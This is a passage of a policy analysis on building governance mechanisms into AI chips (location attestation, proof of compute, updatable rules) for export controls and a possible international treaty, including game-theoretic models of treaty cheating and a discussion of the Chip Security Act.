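Suppose p, the chance of an agreement, is 30 percent. Before subtracting H, the expected damage from abuse, building early gains 2.7 − 0.7 = 2. If abuse would do damage of 50 and has a 2 percent chance of happening, H is 1 and building early is still better than waiting. If the chance is 5 percent, H is 2.5 and waiting is better. Nobody can estimate the chance of abuse closely enough to tell 2 percent from 5. If H is 9 or more, building early is no better than waiting, even if an agreement is certain.

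Governments can decide on research and installation separately, and the two have very different costs. The programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would cost $30 million. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, and at as much as 20 percent with high-level political support. Even 1 percent of $100 billion spent on data centres is $1 billion, more than 30 times the programme's cost. A laboratory prototype also gives nobody new power over anyone's chips, so H is close to zero. The reasoning that leaves a mandate in doubt therefore supports the research fairly clearly, even if p is small. The research alone would not cover any chips, but it would shorten any later wait by several years, and governments could decide about installation when they knew more.

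### The H100 and location checks

Nvidia built attestation into its chips to reassure customers about how a machine is configured. Researchers later used it to show that software can check roughly where an H100 is, without any change to the silicon.

The method, as Transformer describes it, uses landmark servers, trusted machines in known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, and light would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer. Satellite positioning would work less well, because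 its signals don't penetrate data centres and are easy to fake.

The costs look small beside those of new hardware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It expected the landmarks to require 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The demonstration rented servers from Google's cloud instead, so the landmarks may cost less than that. IAPS thought deployment might take as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years.

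Petrie, who now works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the chips. Nvidia was slow to agree in public, and in March 2026 its trade association was still opposing the tracking mandate. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had responded to the same requirement with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to require some foreign cloud companies to use location-reporting software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

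This supports the option argument by showing that a general-purpose component can serve a purpose its maker did not advertise. Nvidia did not need to predict the debate over smuggling to put a signing key in the chip. But the example covers much less than flexHEG does. A location check needs only a key and a clock outside the chip, while a compute cap needs access to the work the chip is doing. A location check also cannot block anything, so a smuggler can disconnect a chip and the authorities will know only that it has stopped responding. Finally, the key was there because customers would pay for it, and they may not pay for a device that can block their work.

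### The Chip Security Act

Congress is now close to requiring checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members led by Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, described plans to add it and two other chip bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. By November the Senate text included all three, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had given feedback without endorsing them. On 4 December Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed, and that the bills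 had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in a draft dated 15 July 2025, required exported chips to have mechanisms that "implement location verification", and moved the deadline from 180 days after enactment to a year. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered on 28 June, requires only a mechanism for reliably checking whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Acceptable mechanisms include signals to a landmark server, periodic audits, and statements by an American company that controls the chips and can account for all of them. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism and can set different requirements for different regions.

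The table gives the deadlines in that text, with dates that assume the president signs the bill in late December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
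| Further assessments | Yearly for three more years | December 2029 to December 2031 |
| Possible requirement for enhanced mechanisms | Within 2 years of an assessment | December 2030 to December 2033 |

These are upper limits. Rehman thinks they are far too long and wants the public to press Commerce to move faster. She considers the one-year wait for basic mechanisms the most important problem, and adds that in the worst case enhanced mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes. As the last row shows, the Act also lets Commerce decide whether to impose the requirement, since it says Commerce "may" do so, while earlier drafts said "shall".

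Congress has in effect chosen the less expensive part of the option. The first requirement relies on techniques that are already feasible on the day of enactment, so it needs no new chip design. More ambitious requirements wait for a study that must cover costs, effects on performance, new security vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat each method at scale. Yearly reviews are a slow way to update the requirements, and they suit a government that doesn't yet know what it will want.

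The Act is a limited way to spread the hardware, though. It applies when a chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one, so it doesn't cover chips that owners abroad already have and keep. It also exempts all chips inside the United States, and Commerce can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and its other export powers have not solved the problem. The department's option to record the location and user of every exported chip may be more valuable for a global agreement. Rehman argues that this should be mandatory, partly because the records could help verify a later treaty. They would also show where the uncovered chips were.

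The Chip Security Act says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, overstates this by describing it as explicitly forbidding kill switches. The clause says only what the Act does not order, and another line preserves whatever enforcement powers the department has under other laws. Still, an agency could not cite the Act as an instruction to require chips that can block a training run. The Act could lead to chips that are better at reporting, but it is a poor foundation for a ruleset-based agreement, in which chips block forbidden work.

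### Building the wrong thing

If the first devices don't suit the agreement that eventually arrives, the money spent on them doesn't shorten the wait. Let s be the chance that the hardware fits the agreement. Building early is then worthwhile when p × s exceeds C / (C + D). With C = 1 and D = 9 as before, and a one in three chance of a fit, p, the probability of an agreement, has to exceed 30 percent instead of 10, before accounting for misuse.

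Updatable rules have their clearest advantage over fixed limits when the hardware is built before the rules are agreed. A manufacturer that builds a cap of 10^26 operations into silicon in 2027 is betting that the eventual agreement will limit operations and set the limit at that number, and the chance of both is small. A programmable device with access to memory and network traffic would suit many more agreements, though not all of them, for the reasons that limit any update. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules, so a state that hurries will fill its data centres with the weakest generation of devices.

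A narrow feature may still be a good investment if it is useful on its own, because its value then depends less on guessing the future rule correctly. Location checks, for example, were cheap to add because the chips already had the key, and they would help prevent smuggling even without a treaty.

### A capability that invites a mandate

Opponents of the Act made a different complaint, that mechanisms built for one purpose tend to be used for others. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out that an earlier version of the bill required location checks and also directed officials to study mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. A location requirement could therefore be the first step toward controlling how chips are used.

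The H100 gives this objection some support. Nvidia added a key for its customers, researchers showed that the key could be used to locate chips, and lawmakers then argued, when they introduced their bill, that the technology already existed. This history shows the value of general-purpose hardware, but also how a commercial feature can become the basis for a legal duty. Petrie and colleagues, who favor flexHEG, sketch a similar route for it, from best practice to requirement and then to international governance.

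So far Congress has moved the other way. The June 2026 text no longer requires Commerce to study workload checks or ways to alter smuggled chips, though the department may still examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Critics got the bill narrowed because the enhanced mechanisms did not exist and officials would have had to ask for them. If every chip already contained an idle guarantee processor, a government could demand more by changing the firmware, and critics would have less time to object. In the formula, this risk belongs in H, and it is greater for a device that can block work than for one that can only sign statements.

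### Who would want it without a rule

Ammann and Dalrymple argue that AI companies and their customers would pay for the device even if no law required it. They compare the market for AI to the market for used cars before the odometer, when sellers knew how far a car had travelled and buyers had to guess. Once sellers could prove the mileage, buyers were more willing to pay. Similarly, a developer could use the device to prove that its model had passed a safety test without handing the model to an auditor, and a data centre could prove that it had not altered a customer's work. Encryption in the same hardware would make it harder to steal a model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets.

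Some of this demand already exists. Petrie and colleagues note that it led chipmakers to add encrypted processing, though at the time this did not yet work across several chips. They also note that Amazon was developing its own network cards to encrypt all traffic between servers. They expected export policy to add to demand, because the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme set security requirements for some foreign data centres that hosted powerful models. When Washington dropped the scheme, one of their two main sources of demand shrank. The Chip Security Act may restore part of it, because the June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that include the mechanisms. Being able to sell to more countries would give vendors a reason to build them in.

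The odometer comparison works for attestation but much less well for limits. Car buyers want to know the mileage, but few would pay extra for a car that could not be driven beyond a certain distance. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that overseas customers who suspect tracking or hidden controls will buy elsewhere. Customers are therefore likely to pay for keys, signatures and encryption, but unlikely to pay for an enclosure that destroys the chip or a processor that can halt a training run. Ammann and Dalrymple concede that the market probably won't develop the technology unaided, and that no company has the right mix of skills and incentives. Their $30 million would pay for a prototype and open standards, but it would not give a company a reason to put the blocking parts into millions of chips. A government would have to pay for those parts or mandate them.

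## Using the same chips for a later treaty

Building the hardware early is fully worthwhile only if chips sold for one purpose can later be used for an agreement that had not yet been drafted. Suppose a cloud company installs 20,000 AI chips, each as fast as an H100, in Malaysia in 2028. Each has a guarantee processor with access to the chip's memory and network traffic, inside a secure enclosure. The chips, dates and laws in this example are invented. At full speed, the 20,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

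The example follows the sequence Petrie and colleagues sketch for flexHEG, from export controls to wider government requirements and then, after an AI incident, to an international agreement.

### Location checks under export controls

When the company buys the chips, American rules require it to show that they stay in Malaysia. Each chip signs replies to landmark servers, which measure the delay. An update can supply the software for this and later change how often a chip answers. The private key must be put in the chip at the factory so that the servers can tell a genuine chip from a computer imitating one.

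An update can't supply the landmark servers or a record of who owns each chip and where it should be. Without that record, a valid reply from near Kuala Lumpur proves only that some genuine chip is there. Someone also has to act when a chip stops responding.

This stage needs little trust between states, because the US government sets the rule and an American manufacturer signs the firmware. Aarne and Petrie note that a mechanism for one country's export controls need not be internationally trustworthy, though openness about how it works would probably help sales. Petrie and colleagues expect the early devices to be makeshift, perhaps a modified network card serving a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a proper enclosure. They hope ordinary use will expose the flaws before anything more serious depends on the devices.

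### Proof of compute for a domestic regulator

In 2030 Malaysia passes a law requiring developers to report any training run above 10^25 operations and to prove that their other runs stayed below that threshold. The company's customers don't want to reveal anything else about their models.

An update installs software that signs the operation counts and sends them along with the data. Petrie and colleagues call these signed counts receipts. Suppose a customer trains a model on all 20,000 chips for 28 hours. Each device signs a count of about 2 × 10^20 operations, the devices add these up to 4 × 10^24, and a final receipt shows the regulator only that the model took fewer than 10^25 operations, not the exact total.

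That receipt covers only a model the customer chose to declare. To show that nobody trained an undeclared one, the company has to account for everything the chips did, which researchers call compute accounting. The chips can perform about 10^26 operations in a month, so a hidden run of 10^25 would use only a tenth of their capacity. Chips that often wait for data leave at least that much capacity unused, and the company has to explain the gap. A device that counts operations inside the chip can show whether that capacity was used. An inspector with only a power meter has to estimate how much computing a declared job should have needed, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

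The hardware for counting and signing has to be in the chips already, because an update cannot add it. An update also cannot supply the law, the penalties or evidence that the company has no other chips elsewhere. A domestic regulator can fill these gaps by ordinary means, such as demanding invoices, visiting the building and prosecuting offenders. It can also tolerate some weaknesses in the device, because a company that exploits them risks prosecution.

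No current American policy leads toward this middle stage. The United States has dropped the worldwide licensing scheme, which might have, and the Chip Security Act covers whether exported chips have been diverted, not what they were used to train.

### A treaty on large training runs

In a hypothetical scenario, an AI system causes a serious incident in 2032, and the United States, China, Malaysia and several other states sign a treaty. The treaty requires the members' approval for training runs above 10^26 operations, and any run above 10^25 must pause at intervals for a safety test.

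An update can supply the new thresholds, the testing software and the treaty members' public keys. The chips have so far accepted only updates signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has to sign the one that ends its own control. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer control by revoking the old key. China would still have to believe that the old firmware left nothing hidden on the chips.

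| Stage | What an update supplies | What the chip must already have | What no update supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Software for signed replies | A private key | Landmark servers; a record of owners and sites |
| Proof of compute | Receipts and totals | A way to observe the work; protected storage | A law, penalties and ordinary inspections |
| Treaty | New thresholds, safety tests and approvers' keys | A way to stop a run; access to the weights; a casing that disables the chip | A design that rivals have examined; inspected factories; a shared registry |

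### A design that rival states can trust

If the chips are American, Beijing has reason to suspect that they will sign false statements about American data centres, or that Washington can spy on the ones in China or shut them down. Washington would worry more about Chinese owners tampering with the chips. If the chips were made in China, these fears would be reversed. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on features inside the chip.

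Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for states to arrive at a device they all trust.

Experts from each side could review an existing design by examining its documents and source code and asking the manufacturer to justify every choice. This is probably the quickest option, but commercial security features are usually meant for lower stakes, and companies finish them in a hurry. Deliberate weaknesses are also hard to find afterwards. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Physical defences are even harder to assess, because the science behind them is less developed than cryptography.

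If the two sides design a new device together, each has to justify its choices to the other during the work, so it has less chance to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be especially necessary for the enclosure. States could probably adapt existing designs for the guarantee processor and its software, including open-source ones such as OpenTitan.

Every chip could have two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and lock down if their outputs differ. Several enclosures could also be nested. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. The extra parts might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. The part that compares the two outputs would still need an enclosure that all the states trusted. In a cheaper variant, each bloc makes the enclosures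 for the other's chips, since each wants a casing that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie reject the same swap for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

Only a review can help with the chips already in Malaysia, because a joint design or paired parts would require new hardware. Petrie and colleagues accept that states would have to rely on the early devices temporarily while an international body worked on a replacement. Updatable firmware would therefore let a treaty start sooner, but the first chips would probably not serve it for their whole working lives.

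### Factories and registries

A sound design is of little use if a factory secretly builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose putting inspectors and cameras in the factories, sending finished guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing sites, and giving each buyer a random selection of devices, so that nobody could steer a tampered batch to a particular customer. They would also intensively test about one finished device in a thousand and physically image some of those to check them against the design.

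Nobody did this for the chips in Malaysia in 2028. The treaty's inspectors could still pick 20 of the 20,000 at random and take them apart. If someone had doctored 5,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 operations in four months, the chance of finding at least one would be about 99.7 percent (1 − 0.75^20). If the states lowered the cap to 10^25, a cheater would need only 1,000 doctored chips for two months, and the chance would fall to about 64 percent. The inspectors would have to take apart about 90 chips to reach 99 percent. An update can lower a cap without changing the hardware, but inspectors then have to look for smaller violations.

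Sampling works poorly against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to steal the weights of a powerful model, and a sample of 20 has only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Imaging also would not reveal a weakness in the approved design, since every chip would match the documents.

Inspectors need a list to choose from at random. Aarne and Petrie want an international registry of the devices, older AI chips that lack them, data centres, chip factories, and some manufacturing equipment. States could do without the registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if other chips were not a concern. Aarne and Petrie think this is very unlikely when states first start relying on the devices.

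The location checks would already have produced part of this registry. The registry could be as useful as any feature built into the chips, because compiling one later would require tracking down chips that had changed hands several times. But the records would belong to the US government, which would have to share them with China.

### Proof or refusal

In a verification-based agreement, the company in Malaysia could run any job but would have to prove what it had run. If the proofs stopped or showed a violation, the other members would retaliate, perhaps by abandoning the limits themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block forbidden jobs.

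Aarne and Petrie think the ruleset's main advantage is that it constrains what states can do in the future. No state can drop the limits overnight, because no state can rewrite the firmware alone. This may matter most to weaker states that doubt a stronger one's promises. The rules also stay on the chips wherever they go. Under a verification-based agreement, a government could falsely claim that 2,000 chips had been lost in transit and use them to reach 10^26 operations in ten months. Under a ruleset, the missing chips would still enforce the limits unless someone had broken their protections.

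Verification is easier to build because the device doesn't have to judge whether a computation is dangerous. It also gives governments less power, because owners know what they are proving and can refuse an unlawful demand. Petrie and colleagues argue that such chips would give states no new coercive power.

If a verification-based agreement collapses, every member has unrestricted chips ready for the work it had renounced, and a sudden race could follow. Under a ruleset, one state could find a flaw that frees all its own chips from the rules, then use its veto to keep the rules in force for everyone else. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this might make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

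They therefore suggest combining the two, with the chips blocking a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and members sharing verified test results for other powerful models. If devices were scarce, states could begin by using them only to test finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training.

### A model of when states would cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states, or blocs, would keep an agreement. If one breaks it and the other finds out, both abandon it and race. The model has four quantities:

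- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that both sides keep. The authors set it to 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on the same scale. If U(W) is 2, a state values winning twice as highly as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race given that it was the first to break the agreement. If the other side finds out at once, this is close to 0.5. If the cheat builds up a long lead in secret, it is higher.

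Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state that breaks the agreement first can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), which is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of beating the rival. It does better by keeping the agreement as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main case, the payoff from winning, U(W), is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. A cheating state's expected payoff is therefore 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, multiplied by its chance of winning, P(W|D). Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so cheating is the worse choice unless P(W|D) exceeds about 0.74, or odds of roughly three to one. If the other side detected the breach at once, the cheating state's expected payoff would be only about 0.68.

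The 0.1 is a judgment based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher without any coordination. The 1.5 is a compromise between a U(W) near 1, for a state that cares mainly about keeping its present position, and a U(W) between 2 and 10, for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size.

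The authors also claim that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D). Their inequality doesn't support this. The hardest case is a cheat who is certain to beat its rival, so that P(W|D) is 1. The condition is then U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which holds when

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two thresholds are equal only when 1/U(W) = 1 − 1/U(W), so U(W) = 2. Below 2 the paper's rule is stricter than necessary, and above 2 it is too lenient. If U(W) is 4, for instance, the agreement counts as safe under that rule at any risk of catastrophe above 25 percent. But at a 30 percent risk, a cheat who was sure to win could expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, almost three times the value of the agreement.

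The last column of the table gives 1 − 2/U(W), the risk needed to deter cheating when the other side reacts at once.

| U(W) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays, if P(doom) is 10% | Risk that always deters, by the authors' rule | Risk that always deters, by the inequality | Risk needed if detection is immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 67% | 33% | None |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 50% | Any above zero |
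| 4 | 28% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The mistake doesn't change the 0.74, but it does change the results for ambitious states. The corrected figures show that, with U(W) at 4 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, such a state would gain by cheating even if its rival found out immediately. Better chips could speed up detection, but in this model that wouldn't save the agreement.

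The model has other acknowledged simplifications. Most governments would rather lose a race to human rivals than suffer a catastrophe, so losing should be worth more than zero. If it is worth 0.3 in the main case, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.68. A state that is already ahead may also see little reason to sign. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it could expect a payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, which in this case would have to make the agreement worth at least 8 percent more to the leader.

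### Why the authors expect verification to be more stable

The two forms of agreement differ mainly in P(W|D). Under an agreement based on proofs, if one side's proofs stop or reveal a violation, the other side can drop the limits on its own chips the same day, so the cheat gains little. Under a ruleset, the other side's chips still enforce the rules, and its engineers may need months to find a way round them while the cheat builds up a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect P(W|D) to be higher under a ruleset and the agreement to be less stable.

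They add that the collapse of a verification-based agreement might be more dangerous, because so much unrestricted computing would be available at once. That raises P(doom), which in the model gives states another reason not to cheat. They see one situation that would favour a ruleset, in which a short burst of forbidden work could win a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. With nearly continuous proofs, this would have to happen within hours, which they don't find plausible at present.

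The argument is reasonable, but its model assumes that a state can cheat whenever it wants to. Under a ruleset, the state first has to defeat the device, and it may never succeed. A ruleset could therefore offer fewer opportunities to cheat but a larger gain from each one. Which effect is greater depends on how secure the devices are, and nobody will know that until experts have spent years attacking them.

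### Chips outside the treaty

The export route would put the mechanism in the wrong places for a treaty between the United States and China. China would mainly want proof from the American data centres that train the leading models, but the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. Petrie and colleagues expect states to add devices to the leading developers' data centres once they decide to cooperate. The treaty would then reuse a tested design, but many of the chips would not have carried it before.

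A state with its own chip industry could also leave the treaty by making chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie say this would be gradual and give the other states time to react. That time might be short, because the rapid growth in computing capacity that helps a new mechanism spread also helps ungoverned chips catch up. If a state's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and all its new chips are ungoverned, they will match the capacity of its governed chips after about nine months.

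For now, other countries could slow such a state down. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think that states could monitor new chips at these few points, or stop production if necessary, and that secret factories for leading AI chips are infeasible today. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading out the supply chain so that no bloc could produce the chips alone.

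Existing chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, and find that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Most existing chips would come under an agreement because their owners declared them. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours.

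Hiding a million chips in one place would be very difficult, but small groups are much easier to hide, as the table shows. The operation counts are based on two months at full speed, and the descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size in H100s | Operations in two months | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^26 | A 10-megawatt site with large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
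| 1,000 | 10^25 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 10^24 | A 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, so they could help enforce a training cap of 10^26 operations. If the treaty's members lower the cap to 10^25 through an update, the new limit will take effect on the governed chips within months, but a forbidden run will then fit into a building that satellites can't pick out. One of the eight proposals would ban training above 10^24 operations, which a hidden container of chips could reach in two months. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hides its chips. If states track every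 new chip, they have to solve this problem only once, when the agreement begins.

### Checking chips that lack the mechanism

Recent research offers other ways to bring deployed chips into an agreement. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, only one of which relies on security features inside the AI chip. Two others use devices outside it. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange, and a trusted computer compares it with the declared work. Sensors measure quantities such as power consumption, while separate trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work.

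Inspectors could add some versions of these devices to existing chips, which helps where the chips are insecure or come from a distrusted supplier. But the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and many of the components don't exist yet. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using these sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

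Simple physical controls could also come first. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that states jointly monitor the entrances of data centres, so that nobody can move AI chips in or out unnoticed. They rate this as highly feasible in under two years and cite START, the arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent. Cameras and guards would work equally well whether the chips had updatable rules, fixed limits or neither. They would confirm where the chips were but not what they were computing.

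States could begin verifying a treaty with cameras, sensors and inspectors, which weakens the claim that a treaty must wait for special chips. This also makes it less valuable to build an updatable mechanism into chips early. An updatable chip would still be better for proving what it had run without exposing a developer's secrets, and it could block a training run, which a power meter can't do.

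It is unclear whether Washington or Beijing would accept any of this. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that both governments appeared to be retreating from stricter rules on large-scale AI, each for fear of falling behind the other. Aarne and Petrie cite the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in 2023, as one sign that states agree on the need to avoid losing control of AI. But a government can share that concern without accepting foreign inspectors or foreign signatures on its chips.

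## Trusting those who can change the rule

When a foreign party signs a chip's rules, the chip's owner worries mainly about what that party might approve next. A buyer of a chip with a fixed hardware limit can test it, decide whether the limit is tolerable, and rely on that judgment for as long as the chip works. If the rules can be updated, the buyer can judge only those in force at the time of purchase, and must trust everyone who will ever be able to change them, including officials who have not yet taken office.

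Nvidia's chips accept firmware that the company signs, so an ordinary buyer already trusts the manufacturer not to misuse updates. But the owner can usually leave an old version running. The flexHEG design would remove that choice by making firmware expire. The extra trust this requires comes mostly from the owner's inability to refuse a new rule rather than from the chip's ability to accept one.

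Suppose the approvers issue an update every three months, and each time there is a 1 percent chance that they adopt a rule the buyer would never have agreed to. Over five years, or 20 updates, the chance of at least one such rule is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20). If the chance is 5 percent each time, the five-year chance is about 64 percent. The 1 and 5 percent figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the updates are independent. A change of government could raise the risk for many updates at once, and any five-year period includes at least one American presidential election.

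| What the buyer relies on | Fixed hardware limit | Updatable rule with expiring firmware |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | The buyer judges it once | The buyer has to judge it again at every update |
| The designer | Hid nothing in the circuitry | The same, and built an update check that accepts only valid signatures |
| The factory | Built the approved design | The same, and installed the right public keys |
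| The rule-makers | Nobody after the sale | Every future approver, or enough of them to block a bad rule |
| The signing keys | No key can change the limit | Every approver keeps its private key from thieves |
| Continued operation | The chip runs until it breaks | Someone keeps signing new versions or extensions |
| Correcting a bad limit | The buyer waits for new chips | The approvers agree to a correction |

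A buyer of a chip with a fixed limit still has to trust the designer and the factory, and is stuck with the limit if it was set badly. The remaining rows all favour a fixed limit, but how much they matter depends on who owns the chips. A state that can veto every update needs to trust the other approvers much less than a cloud company in a country with no vote does.

### Promises that later become inconvenient

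Someone might gain by giving up the power to change a rule. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a fixed rule. Patents are one of their examples. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise the inventor a temporary monopoly to encourage the work. Once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to break the promise. Inventors who foresee this won't do the work. This problem can arise even when everyone is honest and well informed, because the government's best choice changes once the invention exists.

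Chip exports can have the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values the sale of a chip abroad at 10 and would gain another 3 by slowing the chip down after delivery. The price is 80, and the chip is worth 100 to the buyer at full speed and 40 if slowed. If nobody can change the chip, the buyer pays 80 for something worth 100, and the government gets its 10. If the government can change it, then once the buyer has paid, the government gets 13 by slowing the chip and only 10 by leaving it alone. The buyer foresees this and won't pay 80 for a chip worth 40, so the sale falls through and the government gets nothing.

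Reputation can solve this if the government expects to keep selling, because an extra 3 today would not make up for losing later sales worth 10 each. A government that has decided to stop selling has no such reason to hold back, so the buyer's protection is weakest when relations break down, which is when the buyer needs it most.

Treaty partners can be tempted to change a rule in the other direction. A state that agreed to a cap when it was behind may want to drop it when it is about to take the lead. Its rivals would prefer a limit that it can't loosen. An updatable rule can give them most of that assurance if any change requires their signatures.

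Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested, as one possibility, a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect. The same delay for chip rules would give every buyer two years on known terms. But if training methods improve threefold a year, a cap that was right when officials chose it would be nine times too high when it took effect. With six months' notice, it would be only 1.7 times too high.

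### Freedom within a range

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos looked for the best compromise between a binding rule and free choice. In their model, a person divides an income between spending and saving. The person doesn't know in advance how much they will need to spend, but knows they will be tempted to spend too much. A strict rule prevents overspending but can't adjust to a real need, while complete freedom lets the person meet that need but also lets them overspend.

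A small version shows how the trade-off works. Let c be the share of income that the person spends, and let θ measure their need. When planning ahead, they value the outcome at

θ ln(c) + ln(1 − c)

When the time comes, the person gives the second term, for savings, only half its weight. Suppose θ, the need to spend, is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. The planner would like to spend 33, 50 or 67 percent of the income in the three cases, but the tempted spender will spend 50, 67 or 80 percent. The best fixed share, 54 percent whatever the need, recovers about a third of the loss that temptation causes. The best cap, 60 percent with free choice below it, recovers more than half.

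Amador, Werning and Angeletos proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best available rule requires a person to save at least a minimum and lets them choose freely above that. For chips, the nearest equivalent is to let approvers move the cap within a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 operations, that no update can change. The range needs both a lower and an upper limit because approvers may be tempted to tighten the cap to hurt a rival or loosen it to join a race.

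The result assumes that nobody else can check the person's need. If a bank could confirm a medical emergency, the rule could allow extra spending for emergencies. Rules on AI have a similar difficulty, since approvers can claim that a new danger justifies a restriction and outsiders may be unable to confirm it. The analogy is limited because the model has one person with one temptation, while a treaty has several states that may want opposite things.

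### Why adjustable treaties can be easier to sign

Scholars of treaties view flexibility more favourably. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner examined escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a trade commitment. Governments can't predict how strongly voters or industries will later demand protection. Without an escape clause, a government under heavy pressure may abandon the treaty, and one that foresees this may never sign. An escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided that using it carries some penalty, since every government would otherwise use it all the time.

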